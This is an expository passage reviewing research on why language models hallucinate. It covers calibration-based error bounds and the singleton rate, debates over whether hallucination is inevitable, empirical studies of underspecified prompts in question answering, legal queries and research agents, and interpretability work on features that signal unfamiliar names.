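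Pretraining favours a small δ because of how it penalises predictions. Suppose the model generates birthdays for the 200 people less often, giving the known birthdays 90% of its probability instead of 80%. Its error rate falls to about 10%. The penalty (the negative logarithm of the probability) falls by 0.12 on each known birthday but rises by 0.69 on each unknown one. Since unknown birthdays make up a fifth of the text, the average penalty rises by 0.04, and training pushes the model back towards 80%.

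For any model, if we multiply the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by a factor s and then rescale all probabilities so they add up to one, the absolute value of the rate at which the average penalty changes with s equals δ at s = 1. A model with a large δ could therefore reduce its penalty with a simple adjustment, which a large neural network should be able to learn.

The argument assumes that the penalty measures how badly the model predicts new text from the same source. That is roughly true when the model sees each text once, because it has to predict the text before learning from it. If it sees the same texts many times, it can reduce its penalty by assigning them a higher probability than new text.

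OpenAI published measurements of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training with reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reproduce them as evidence that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that later training can change this. They also conclude that an assistant that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in the sense of the theorem, though it could still tell users accurately how likely each of its answers is to be right.

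### Counting facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues estimate the lower bound from the training text, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a sample contains ten birthday statements: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one about each of two private people. If we remove one statement at random, that birthday will be missing from the other nine only if the statement was about one of the private people, which has a 20% chance of happening. So about 20% of further statements from the same source should be about birthdays that the sample doesn't contain.

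This share is the singleton rate, sr. It equals the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples, N. Because it is a share of statements rather than people, the rate in the sample is 2/10 = 0.2, even though two of the four people appear once. A model doesn't necessarily get the facts that appear once wrong. It could memorise both private birthdays and still have no basis for the birthdays outside the sample.

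Theorem 3 covers questions as well as free-standing statements, and it counts "I don't know" as a valid answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and min|E_c| is the smallest such number. For birthdays it is 364. The 2 is there because each question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The term with N allows for chance in which facts the sample contains.

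With a singleton rate of 0.20 and 100 million training examples, the bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ, or about 0.18 − δ. A calibrated model therefore gets at least about 18% of birthdays wrong. The number of examples matters a great deal:

| Training examples | Term for chance | Lower bound with δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.42 | −2.22 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 100 million | 0.0146 | 0.180 |
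| 10 billion | 0.0017 | 0.193 |

With 1,000 examples the bound is negative, and an error rate can't be negative, so the theorem gives no information. At this singleton rate, the bound rises above zero only after about 330,000 examples. The singleton rate for country capitals is about zero, so the theorem gives no information about them at any sample size.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated models have error rates close to the lower bound. With 100 million examples, one method has an error rate of at most 0.201. Its formula matches a model that remembers every birthday it has seen and spreads its probability evenly over all dates for birthdays it hasn't seen. The singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve in this setting.

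Adding "I don't know" to the training text reduces these errors only in proportion to how often that answer appears. If half of the training answers about private people's birthdays are "I don't know", a calibrated model will also decline half of the time when asked for an unfamiliar person's birthday, and name a date the other half. To decline every time, it would have to say "I don't know" more often than that answer appears in the training text.

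### Testing the relationship

The theorem applies to an idealised setting, so experiments are needed to show whether real models behave similarly. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of the bound, which calls singletons "monofacts". They trained simple models that predict each item from the one before it, using 10,000 film facts per model. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They varied the monofact rate by repeating some facts more than others. As the rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%.

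At a monofact rate of 100%, a perfectly calibrated model would have produced almost only false statements. The result still fits the bound, because miscalibration rose with the monofact rate. Miao and Kearns found that the strength of the relationship varied considerably between models, so they treat the formula as a guide to the direction of the effect rather than its size.

They also deliberately made models miscalibrated. They fine-tuned T5-Small, an older Google model, on 10,000 invented biographies with a monofact rate of about 28%, and repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. False statements in freely generated biographies fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same, whereas it kept improving slowly in a model trained without the repetition.

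In two versions of GPT-2, repeating examples at the start of training reduced hallucination by 8–10%, but repeating them at the end increased it. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may generate the repeated facts too often. Like the model that avoids the 200 people, it would then make fewer errors by generating more of the facts it has already learned.

These experiments support the theory only for small models, and the largest of these were fine-tuned on such data rather than pretrained on it. The journal lists the reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", apparently two of the theorem's authors, so the review was not entirely independent.

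A larger model showed a similar pattern on partly predictable facts. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to propose a material's chemical formula from its elements and properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. As this share rose, the model produced more correct formulas that were not in its training data, and more false ones.

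The earlier bound assumes that every unseen statement is equally unlikely to be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues replace this with an assumption that suits science better, that the training data make some unseen statements plausible without showing whether they are true. A model that proposes these statements will average one discovery per hallucination if each has a 50% chance of being true, and one discovery per four hallucinations if each has a 20% chance.

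Some of the "false" formulas may be valid, because the researchers gave credit only for the exact material in the database. They found that training the model on the same examples three or five times increased miscalibration most at high monofact rates. The number of discoveries then stopped rising with the monofact rate. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts the model's behaviour only if the model is calibrated.

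### How often a fact has to appear

A larger body of research compares accuracy with how often a fact appears in the training data, without testing the theorem itself. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Models with up to 176 billion parameters were more accurate on questions with more such documents, and the paper reports both causal and correlational evidence. It estimates that the models of the time would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with few such documents.

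*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) confirmed the link for several models with public training data. In Pythia-12B, accuracy rose with how often the training data mentions a subject and, less strongly, with how often it uses the particular name in the question. A model may therefore answer a question correctly when it uses a common name for a person, but fail the same question when it uses a rarer name for them.

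A subject's popularity is only a rough guide to how often the training text states a particular fact about it. *LMEnt* (2025) therefore breaks down small models' accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects, by both popularity and fact frequency. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* used 557 questions based on Wikidata and found that models were generally more accurate on the names of institutions and places than on their founding years. The gap was wider for prominent subjects. The paper suggests that each fact needs enough mentions of its own, and a famous university's name may appear far more often than its founding year. This supports counting facts rather than subjects, as the singleton rate does.

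More recent models still have this weakness. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) measured the accuracy of claims in models' long answers about popular and rare subjects. GPT-5 scored 0.74–0.88 for popular subjects and 0.50–0.63 for rare ones. It did better than the smaller Llama and Qwen models at every level of popularity. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) likewise concludes that larger models have improved average performance but still fail on rare facts.

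These results fit the theorem, but they don't show that unseen facts cause most of the errors. The experiments with synthetic biographies showed that models need many repetitions to store facts efficiently, so models probably also miss many facts that the text mentions five or ten times. The singleton rate doesn't include these facts. A real model's error rate could therefore be far above the bound even if the theorem applies to it.

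### The limits of the bound

Theorem 3 applies to calibrated models, but post-training can make a chatbot abstain more often than people do in its training text, so the theorem doesn't directly explain why a chatbot invents a birthday. Explaining DeepSeek-V3's answers also requires explaining why post-training didn't teach it to decline. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests that reward guessing are partly responsible.

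The theorem also assumes that users' questions have the same distribution as those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and expect error rates to be higher when the assumption fails. That seems likely if people mostly ask about obscure subjects, but the error rate could be lower than the singleton rate if they mostly ask about capitals and celebrities.

The theorem also leaves out errors from false statements in the training text, which a model may repeat. On the other hand, the first version of the theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), allowed only one fact per document, while real documents usually contain several related facts. Kalai and Vempala note there that related facts might make models less likely to hallucinate, in which case their lower bound would not apply. For instance, a school yearbook narrows down the birth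 years of everyone in it.

The singleton rate doesn't readily explain invented references or letter-counting errors. Theorem 1 covers such cases because it applies regardless of why a model fails to separate valid statements from errors. If the best model of a given design misclassifies 10% of the test items, every calibrated model of that design has an error rate of at least about 20% minus the small ratio |V|/|E|.

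### Is hallucination inevitable?

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a much broader claim, that hallucination is mathematically inevitable and an intrinsic property of language models. It relies partly on a proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) that doesn't involve calibration or rare facts.

Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a computer program that gives an output for every possible input. They assume that a "ground truth" assigns exactly one correct output to each input. They define a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of training, it gives an incorrect output for at least one input.

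The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor developed to compare infinite sets. List all the models in one column and all the questions in a row. Then choose a truth that contradicts model 1 on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **no** |
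| Truth | no | yes | yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. The list can include each model at every stage of its training, so more training doesn't help. If questions can have more than two answers, the correct answer to question 3 can differ from the first three models' answers, the correct answer to question 4 from the first four models' answers, and so on. Each model then gives infinitely many wrong answers.

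This proof applies to any architecture and any amount of training data. But it defines the true answers so that they contradict the models, whereas real birthdays and capitals don't depend on what a model would answer. The proof therefore shows that no program can be right about every possible truth, but leaves open whether a program must be wrong about the facts people actually ask about, and how often.

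Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models without further training. They describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, and a calculator to do sums such as 3 + 8. It answers "I don't know" to everything else. By Theorem 1, this system must be miscalibrated, but someone could still build it.

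The two sides disagree here mainly because they define hallucination differently. If the correct answer to a question is "Tokyo", Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination because it isn't the one correct output, while Kalai and colleagues count it as valid. An honest "I don't know" is not a hallucination in the usual sense of the word, so the proof by Xu and colleagues shows that models will sometimes fail to give the right answer, not that they will invent one.

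Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but question its practical importance. Infinitely many errors can still be very rare. Suppose a model answers every question of up to 10,000 characters correctly and every longer one wrongly. It is wrong on infinitely many possible questions, but if only one in a million questions people ask is that long, its error rate is one in a million.

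Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired, given enough good training data and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs will be. They assume no patterns in language, so the method could need far more text than exists. They also set aside the situation that Kalai and Vempala studied, in which the training data don't match the world. Their result offers no way to answer questions about a birthday that no text records.

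| | Assumptions about the model | Assumptions about the facts | Is "I don't know" an error? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Any program that always gives an output | One correct output per input, chosen to contradict the model | Yes, unless it is the correct output | Infinitely many errors, with no estimate of how often they occur |
| Suzuki and colleagues | A suitable training method with enough good data | One or more acceptable outputs per input | Only if it is not an acceptable output | Errors can be as rare as desired |
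| Kalai and colleagues, Theorem 3 | Calibrated | Arbitrary facts, some of them absent from the training text | No | An error rate of at least about the singleton rate |

The database with a calculator refutes the claim that every possible system must hallucinate, but it can't generalise. None of these proofs establishes how well a model of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, can both generalise and recognise when it is guessing.

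## What happens when a prompt leaves out information the question needs

The lower bounds on errors assume that every question has a fixed set of right answers. But people often leave out something that determines which answer is right, such as who they are asking about. Researchers call such a prompt underspecified. A model that had memorised everybody's birthday still couldn't answer "When was she born?" if nothing in its context identified the woman.

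### Kinds of missing context

What a prompt leaves out affects whether several answers are true, or none:

| Kind | Example | Answers that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Missing referent | "Of which tribe was this chief?" | Several true answers, depending on the chief |
| Ambiguous term | "What is a transformer?" | Several true answers, including an electrical device and a neural network |
| Missing document | "When does the attached lease end?", with nothing attached | One true answer, which the model has no access to |
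| Missing condition | Who is liable for a goat that injured two farmhands, without the state or the goat's owner | Several answers, each true under some conditions |
| False presupposition | "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" | None, because he won only one |
| Unstated preference | "What book should I read next?" | Many acceptable answers, none of them true or false |

The question about the chief appears in *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models respond when a question doesn't name its subject. The questions about transformers and books come from *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024). The goat appears in *Thomson* (2026), in a test of whether models notice missing facts in legal queries.

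When a prompt leaves out a referent or uses an ambiguous term, the user usually has one answer in mind, and the others are true but useless. "PanGenome Graph Builder", for example, doesn't help someone asking about a committee called PGGB. When a prompt leaves out a condition, the answer can depend on it, so the goat's owner might be liable in one state but not in another. *QuestBench* formalises a simple version of this as a reasoning problem that can be solved once one missing value is supplied. For example, you can work out when a train will arrive from its departure time and speed if you also know the distance.

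The lease has an end date, but a model that hasn't seen the document has no basis for naming one. Any date it gives is a hallucination, even if the date is correct. Adding detail can't fix the question about Einstein, so the only good reply is to correct the user.

To estimate how common such queries are in benchmarks, Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o label 3,580 queries sampled from five datasets, 2,500 of them from Chatbot Arena. It labelled 18.7% as subjective, 1.9% as ambiguous and 18.3% as incomplete, meaning that they lacked information essential to any answer. A query could get more than one label. For example, "What is the best team in the league?" is both incomplete and subjective.

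A looser standard gives a much higher figure. When Malaviya and colleagues asked three models whether each query needed more context, all three answered yes for 1,881 queries, or 53%. These include a request for help with a first pumpkin pie, which a model can answer usefully without information about the user's diet or the number of guests. Both counts rely on models' judgements, so they are rough estimates.

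### One answer from many readings

When a question has several readings, the probability of an answer combines its probabilities under each of them:

p(a | q) = Σᵢ p(i | q) × p(a | i, q)

Here q is the question, a is an answer and i is a reading of the question, such as a particular chief. The weight p(i | q) is the probability of that reading, and p(a | i, q) is the probability of the answer under it. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) use this idea in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. They use a model to generate possible clarifications of a question, then add each one to the prompt and average the answers. The formula describes a model's output and doesn't imply that the model lists the readings internally.

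Suppose a model spreads its probability over four chiefs when asked "Of which tribe was this chief?" All the probabilities in this table are invented:

| Reading | Weight | Lakota | Apache | Nez Perce | Another answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting Bull | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Geronimo | 0.25 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Chief Joseph | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Cochise | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
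| All readings | 1 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

Each entry in the last row is the sum of the entries above it, each multiplied by its reading's weight. For "Apache", this gives 0.25 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.33.

If the program always picks the most likely answer, it will print "Lakota" every time. The user sees neither that answer's 38% probability nor the other possible answers. "Lakota" is correct for Sitting Bull but wrong if the user meant Geronimo. Naming Geronimo in the question would rule out the other readings and raise the probability of "Apache" to 96%.

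If the program samples at random instead, 94% of its answers will be true of the chief in the reading that produced them. But only 33% will be "Apache", and about a quarter of those will come from the reading where the chief is Cochise. A test that accepts only "Apache" would show a 67% error rate, even though 6% of the answers are false under the reading that produced them.

Hou and colleagues distinguish uncertainty caused by the question from uncertainty caused by the model. If we treat "another answer" as a single answer, the entropy of the last row is 1.24, and the average entropy within a reading is 0.22. The difference, 1.02, measures how much the answers depend on the reading. Learning more about the four chiefs could remove the 0.22, but the 1.02 would disappear only if the user said which chief they meant. The entropy that Farquhar and colleagues calculate from ten sampled answers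 measures only the total, so it doesn't show whether the answers vary because the question is vague or because the model lacks the fact.

Comparing answers can also hide an ambiguity. Geronimo and Cochise were both Apache, so the answer "Apache" doesn't show which of them it refers to. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, therefore measure the entropy of the readings themselves, which is 1.29 in this example. They also point out that a model may give the same answer for several readings because it has learned about only one of them. Two wordings of the same reading can also produce different answers, which makes a clear question look ambiguous.

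Nahum and colleagues tested their method on three benchmarks that mix ambiguous and clear inputs. It averaged 63.3 at telling the two apart, compared with 60.9 for methods that compare answers. Guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100, so neither approach detects ambiguity reliably.

How likely a model is to choose each interpretation of a question depends largely on its training, so its choice may not suit the person asking. "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" probably refers to the American bill, but a Canadian may well mean the Canadian one. Malaviya and colleagues found signs that models' default answers best suit people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The evidence is limited because human and model evaluators agreed only weakly to moderately.

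### When a vague question produces a false statement

Unlike the answer "Lakota", which is true of somebody, a longer answer can combine details from several readings of the prompt into a statement that fits no real person. Suppose two people are called Maria Lopez, a chemist from Lima and a judge from Madrid. If a biography begins "Maria Lopez is a chemist", the word "chemist" should rule out the judge and make "Lima" the likely birthplace. If the model gives that word too little weight, as in knowledge overshadowing, it may write that the chemist was born in Madrid.

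If a user asks when their lease ends but doesn't include the lease, the model's prediction is a mixture over every lease they might have signed. The most likely end date reflects what leases usually contain and has no connection with the user's own lease. If the user asks what year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, any year the model names is false because he won only one.

Whether the answer names the person or repeats the question's wording also matters. If a user asks about "this chief" and means Geronimo, the answer "Sitting Bull was Lakota" is true and lets the user notice the misunderstanding, while "This chief was Lakota" is false and gives the user no way to find out.

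### Removing the referent from 142 questions

Sadi and colleagues took 142 factual questions from existing tests and wrote a second version of each without its main referent. For example, one question about a chief included the name Geronimo only in the original version. They gave both versions to five models with public weights and scored the answers with the same key. Because the two versions of each question are about the same subject, the results can't be due to the vague questions covering harder subjects. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any answers.

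| Outcome | Full question | Referent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for clarification, or no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Selective risk (wrong answers as a share of answers given) | 39.1% | 52.0% |

Removing the referent reduced the number of correct answers by almost half, and the models asked for clarification on about a third of prompts. When they did answer, they were wrong more often than before (their selective risk rose), but the share of all prompts that ended in a wrong answer did not rise.

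The two selective risks cover different sets of prompts, because the models declined to answer many of the incomplete ones. A fairer comparison uses the 469 cases in which the same model answered both versions of a question. In 97 of these, the model got the full version right and the incomplete one wrong, while in 20 it did the reverse. The error rate was about 16 percentage points higher on the incomplete versions.

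| Model | Clarification or no answer, referent removed | Selective risk, full question | Selective risk, referent removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 38.6% | 50.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 35.9% | 34.5% | 50.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% |

All five models asked for clarification about equally often, perhaps because some of the shortened questions were more obviously incomplete than others. The increase in selective risk varied much more, from 3 percentage points for Nemotron to 18 for Gemma 3.

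Users would rarely have been able to tell that a model was guessing. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) included the referent the model had assumed or a note that something was missing. This count comes from a text search, which may have missed some. A hedge such as "I think" appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to full questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

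The models' answers were also wrong more often on specialist questions (57.4%) than on general ones (34.0%). Removing the referent had about the same effect on both groups. Many of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a test designed to elicit common misconceptions, so the rarity of the facts doesn't fully explain the gap.

Fourteen questions accidentally tested what happens when a document is missing. They refer to a list of options, as in "Which of the following", but the researchers hadn't included the list in either version. The models declined to answer only 9 of the 70 prompts with the fuller wording, and 91.8% of their answers to the rest were wrong according to the key. Selective risk still rises from 34.1% to 48.8% when these 14 questions are excluded, so they don't account for the main result.

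### How to interpret the error rate

Because the answer key didn't change, a model that correctly named another chief's tribe was marked wrong. Sadi and colleagues had no separate category for such answers, so the selective risk of 52.0% includes both false statements and true statements about something else, in unknown proportions, and can't be treated as a hallucination rate. Some correct answers were probably lucky guesses about what the question meant. Shortening also removed more information from some questions than from others, and some shortened questions still narrowed the answer down considerably.

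The results may depend on the models' settings. Sadi and colleagues ran three of the models at their lowest reasoning level, turned reasoning off in the two Gemma models, and told all five to answer "accurately and concisely". With more reasoning, the models might have detected more of the gaps. The instruction to be concise may also have made them less likely to state their assumptions. The researchers didn't vary these settings or test any proprietary models.

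Sadi and colleagues also changed 247 labels after the scoring. Two raters had agreed on 92.5% of the answers they both checked for correctness, but both had been marking requests for clarification as wrong. The researchers discovered this in a review, using an AI model to flag possible cases, and relabelled these replies as abstentions.

The correction accounts for 238 of the 239 abstentions on incomplete questions. The remaining one was a reply that reached its length limit without producing text. With the original labels, selective risk on incomplete questions would have been as high as 68%. The researchers based the new labels on scoring rules they had registered in advance, and published the old labels so that others can check each change. An earlier release of the study used the uncorrected figures.

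### Vague questions in existing benchmarks

A much larger study found a similar relationship but couldn't establish its cause. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) analysed 369,837 queries from 13 question-answering datasets. They used a language model to label each query for 17 features, such as whether it lacked specific details. Then they generated six paraphrases of each query, had GPT-4o answer them, and scored the answers automatically. They called a query safe if none of the six answers counted as a hallucination, borderline if one to three did, and risky if four or more.

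A query that lacked specific details had 2.4 times the odds of falling into a riskier category, after accounting for its other features. The odds were 1.24 times as high for queries containing words that refer back to something, such as "she", 1.10 times as high for queries containing words with several meanings, and only 1.06 times as high for queries with a presupposition. True presuppositions are common in ordinary questions, so the last figure doesn't show that false ones are harmless. Answerability had the strongest association with risk, and answerable queries had odds about two thirds lower.

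Watson and colleagues warn against treating these associations as causes. Vague queries may be harder for other reasons, a problem that Sadi and colleagues avoid by using paired questions. The scoring compares each answer with a reference answer, so it can count a true answer to another reading of the query as a hallucination. All the answers came from a single model released in 2024.

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, tested the opposite change by adding information to underspecified questions. They used a small language model to classify 3,824 questions from four benchmarks. The model classed 15.9% of TriviaQA questions and 53.4% of FRAMES questions as underspecified. These shares are approximate because the model was right on only 77% of 150 expert-checked questions.

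Language models then rewrote the underspecified questions to make them specific. The table shows how closely two models' answers matched the reference answers before and after rewriting, measured by the overlap in their words (F1):

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% → 57.3% | 38.8% → 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% → 51.8% | 41.2% → 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% → 83.6% | 76.0% → 74.4% |
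| FRAMES | 24.4% → 41.6% | 37.1% → 46.5% |

The paper is inconsistent about the size of some gains. For example, its text gives 56.7% instead of 51.8% for GPT-4o on HotpotQA after rewriting.

The scores improved in seven of the eight cases, but the models that rewrote the questions had access to the reference answers, so they could add hints or change a question to fit its answer. Huang and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound.

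The question in the paper's title illustrates the difficulty. GPT-4o answered "Leicester City", which the benchmark counts as wrong. When the question is rewritten to ask which English Premier League club had the highest revenue, the answer becomes "Manchester City". But the Championship is England's second division, where Leicester City has recently played. The original answer may well have been right for the question as worded, and the rewrite changed which league the question was about. At least some of the improvement may therefore come from making questions match their answer keys rather than from preventing false statements.

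### Missing facts in legal questions

Legal questions are useful for studying missing information because a single fact can change the answer. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026) contains 58 complete legal queries and 144 versions that lack a material fact. They cover six areas of law and 24 jurisdictions in the United States, and practising attorneys annotated them. A model has to recognise that a fact is missing, identify it, and avoid reaching a conclusion too early.

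The main score for identifying missing facts is

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

Recall is the share of the missing facts that the model identifies. Precision is the share of the facts it flags that are missing. F2 combines the two and gives more weight to recall, because overlooking a crucial fact is worse than asking for an unnecessary one. If a model finds 44% of the missing facts and half of the facts it flags are missing, its F2 is 0.45.

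None of the ten leading models scored above 0.46, and their median recall was 0.44. Some added caveats to every answer, which can't help a user work out which questions need more detail. Others answered as if the prompt had included the missing facts. No model both qualified its answers to incomplete queries and answered complete ones directly.

When a model invents a missing fact, its answer can be false about the user's case even if it describes the law correctly. Suppose the user with the goat lives in Ohio, but the model assumes Texas. An accurate statement of the law that names Texas would be true but irrelevant. If the model only says "You are liable", it makes an unsupported claim about the user's case.

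*LexPilot* (2026) examined how three models respond when members of the public leave essential details out of questions about Chinese civil cases. The models told users about the missing details only 4.2–7.3% of the time. They predicted a verdict outright 34.4–41.3% of the time, and another 19.7–32.0% of the time they gave general advice without discussing how the missing details might affect it.

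Sadi and colleagues found a much higher clarification rate, 33.7%. The studies used different models and prompts, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the kind of omission may partly explain the difference. The phrase "this chief" clearly refers to something missing from the prompt, while a story about an injured farmhand can seem complete to a reader who doesn't know that liability depends on the state.

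### Well-cited answers to a different question

Vague questions don't always make an answer's claims less well supported. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested deep research agents, which use a language model to search the web repeatedly and write a long report. They first studied how three junior researchers revised their queries after an unsatisfactory report. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query included information missing from the first. Of these 176 first queries, 45% lacked limits on scope (such as a period or population), 37% lacked precise terminology, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer.

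The team then removed the same kinds of information from queries in three benchmarks. They gave three agents both versions and scored every report according to how well it met the needs expressed in the full query. The scores fell sharply when they removed all three kinds:

| Benchmark | DR Tulu | GPT-5.4 with search tools | Tongyi DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 0.79 → 0.29 | 0.61 → 0.22 | 0.84 → 0.33 |
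| ScholarQA-Bench | 0.48 → 0.31 | 0.52 → 0.38 | 0.44 → 0.21 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 0.46 → 0.26 | 0.39 → 0.21 | 0.43 → 0.26 |

Leaving out only the scope or the terminology also reduced most scores significantly, while leaving out preferences usually mattered less.

One query asked about using nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the query no longer mentioned the operation, DR Tulu's report dealt mainly with people coughing up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But missing information doesn't always make a report worse. When another query used "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent" in place of "sodium hydroxide" and "zeolite", the report still covered the original materials, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

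The agents seldom asked what the user meant. With all three kinds of information missing, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13–18% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and the other two agents did so in at most 2%. More often, they proceeded without acknowledging the gap. In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more of their score than reports that acknowledged no gap. Stating an assumption may not have caused the larger loss, since agents may do so mainly when a query is especially vague.

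The agents also took a smaller share of their search terms from the user's query. In most cases, a larger share came from outside the query, earlier searches and the documents they had found. These terms probably came from the model's weights, as the agents filled gaps in the query with the interpretations that training had made likely.

Despite this, the share of cited documents that supported the claims they were cited for (citation precision) did not fall significantly. When all three kinds of information were missing, it went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. Wen and colleagues conclude that vague queries lead to reports that don't meet users' needs, but not to more hallucination.

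This is compatible with the rise in errors that Sadi and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Sadi and colleagues scored whether an answer was right for the question the user originally meant. The closest equivalent in the study of research agents is the score for meeting the user's needs, which also fell. Sadi and colleagues had no equivalent of citation precision, which measures whether the sources support a report's claims, whichever question the report answers.

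Both results follow from the mixture formula if removing information spreads the probability over more readings while the answers within each reading stay about as accurate. In the four-chiefs example, 94% of the answers were true of the chief they described, but only 33% matched what the user wanted. Search may help keep an agent's claims supported, because the agent can find documents about whichever reading it chooses. The models in the 142-question experiment had only their weights to draw on, so they could choose the wrong reading and also recall the fact incorrectly.

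The evidence that hallucination did not increase is weaker than the evidence that the reports met users' needs less well. Citation precision covers only the documents an agent cites, so it misses claims without a source. Even with complete queries, about half of the documents DR Tulu cited did not support its claims. Wen and colleagues couldn't measure citation precision for Tongyi DeepResearch because its reports contain no explicit citations. Finding no significant difference also doesn't prove that the rates were equal.

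## Why models answer instead of abstaining or asking

A model that lacks a fact could say so, and one that receives an ambiguous question could ask what the user means. The research agents did this for only a small share of incomplete queries. Perhaps models don't detect that information is missing, or they detect it but the detection has too little effect on the output. Training may also have rewarded guessing, which could weaken both the detection of a gap and the response to it.

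### A signal for unfamiliar names

Unlike the three-fact memory, some language models have a mechanism that responds to unfamiliar names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for it in two sizes of Gemma 2, a Google model, and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They first tested what each model could recall about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they used sparse autoencoders to find the features active at the last token of each name, and scored every feature:

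s = share of unknown subjects that activate it − share of known subjects that activate it

A feature with a score near 1 responds almost only to unknown subjects, and one with a score near −1 responds almost only to known ones. The best features of each kind worked for all four types of subject. In the smaller Gemma model, the unknown-subject feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and to a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", while the known-subject feature responds to the correct names.

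To test whether these features affect answers, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's running sum. When they strengthened the feature for unknown subjects, the chat version of the smaller Gemma model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. Removing that direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. The model had declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it invented facts about him when they strengthened the feature for known subjects. Strengthening this feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models.

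The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma, before post-training, but their features also control refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have connected refusals to a signal that pretraining had already produced. The signal also affects recall. Attention heads that extract a subject's attributes attend more to known names, and Ferrando and colleagues reduced this attention by strengthening the feature for unknown subjects.

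In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, refusal is the default in conversations. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever the prompt has the form of a conversation between a user and an assistant, and an unfamiliar name makes them stronger. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball". When asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replies that it can't find a record of him. Artificially activating the "known answer" features makes it name an apparently random sport for Batkin, such as chess. Outside the conversation format, the model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

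### Familiar names and missing facts

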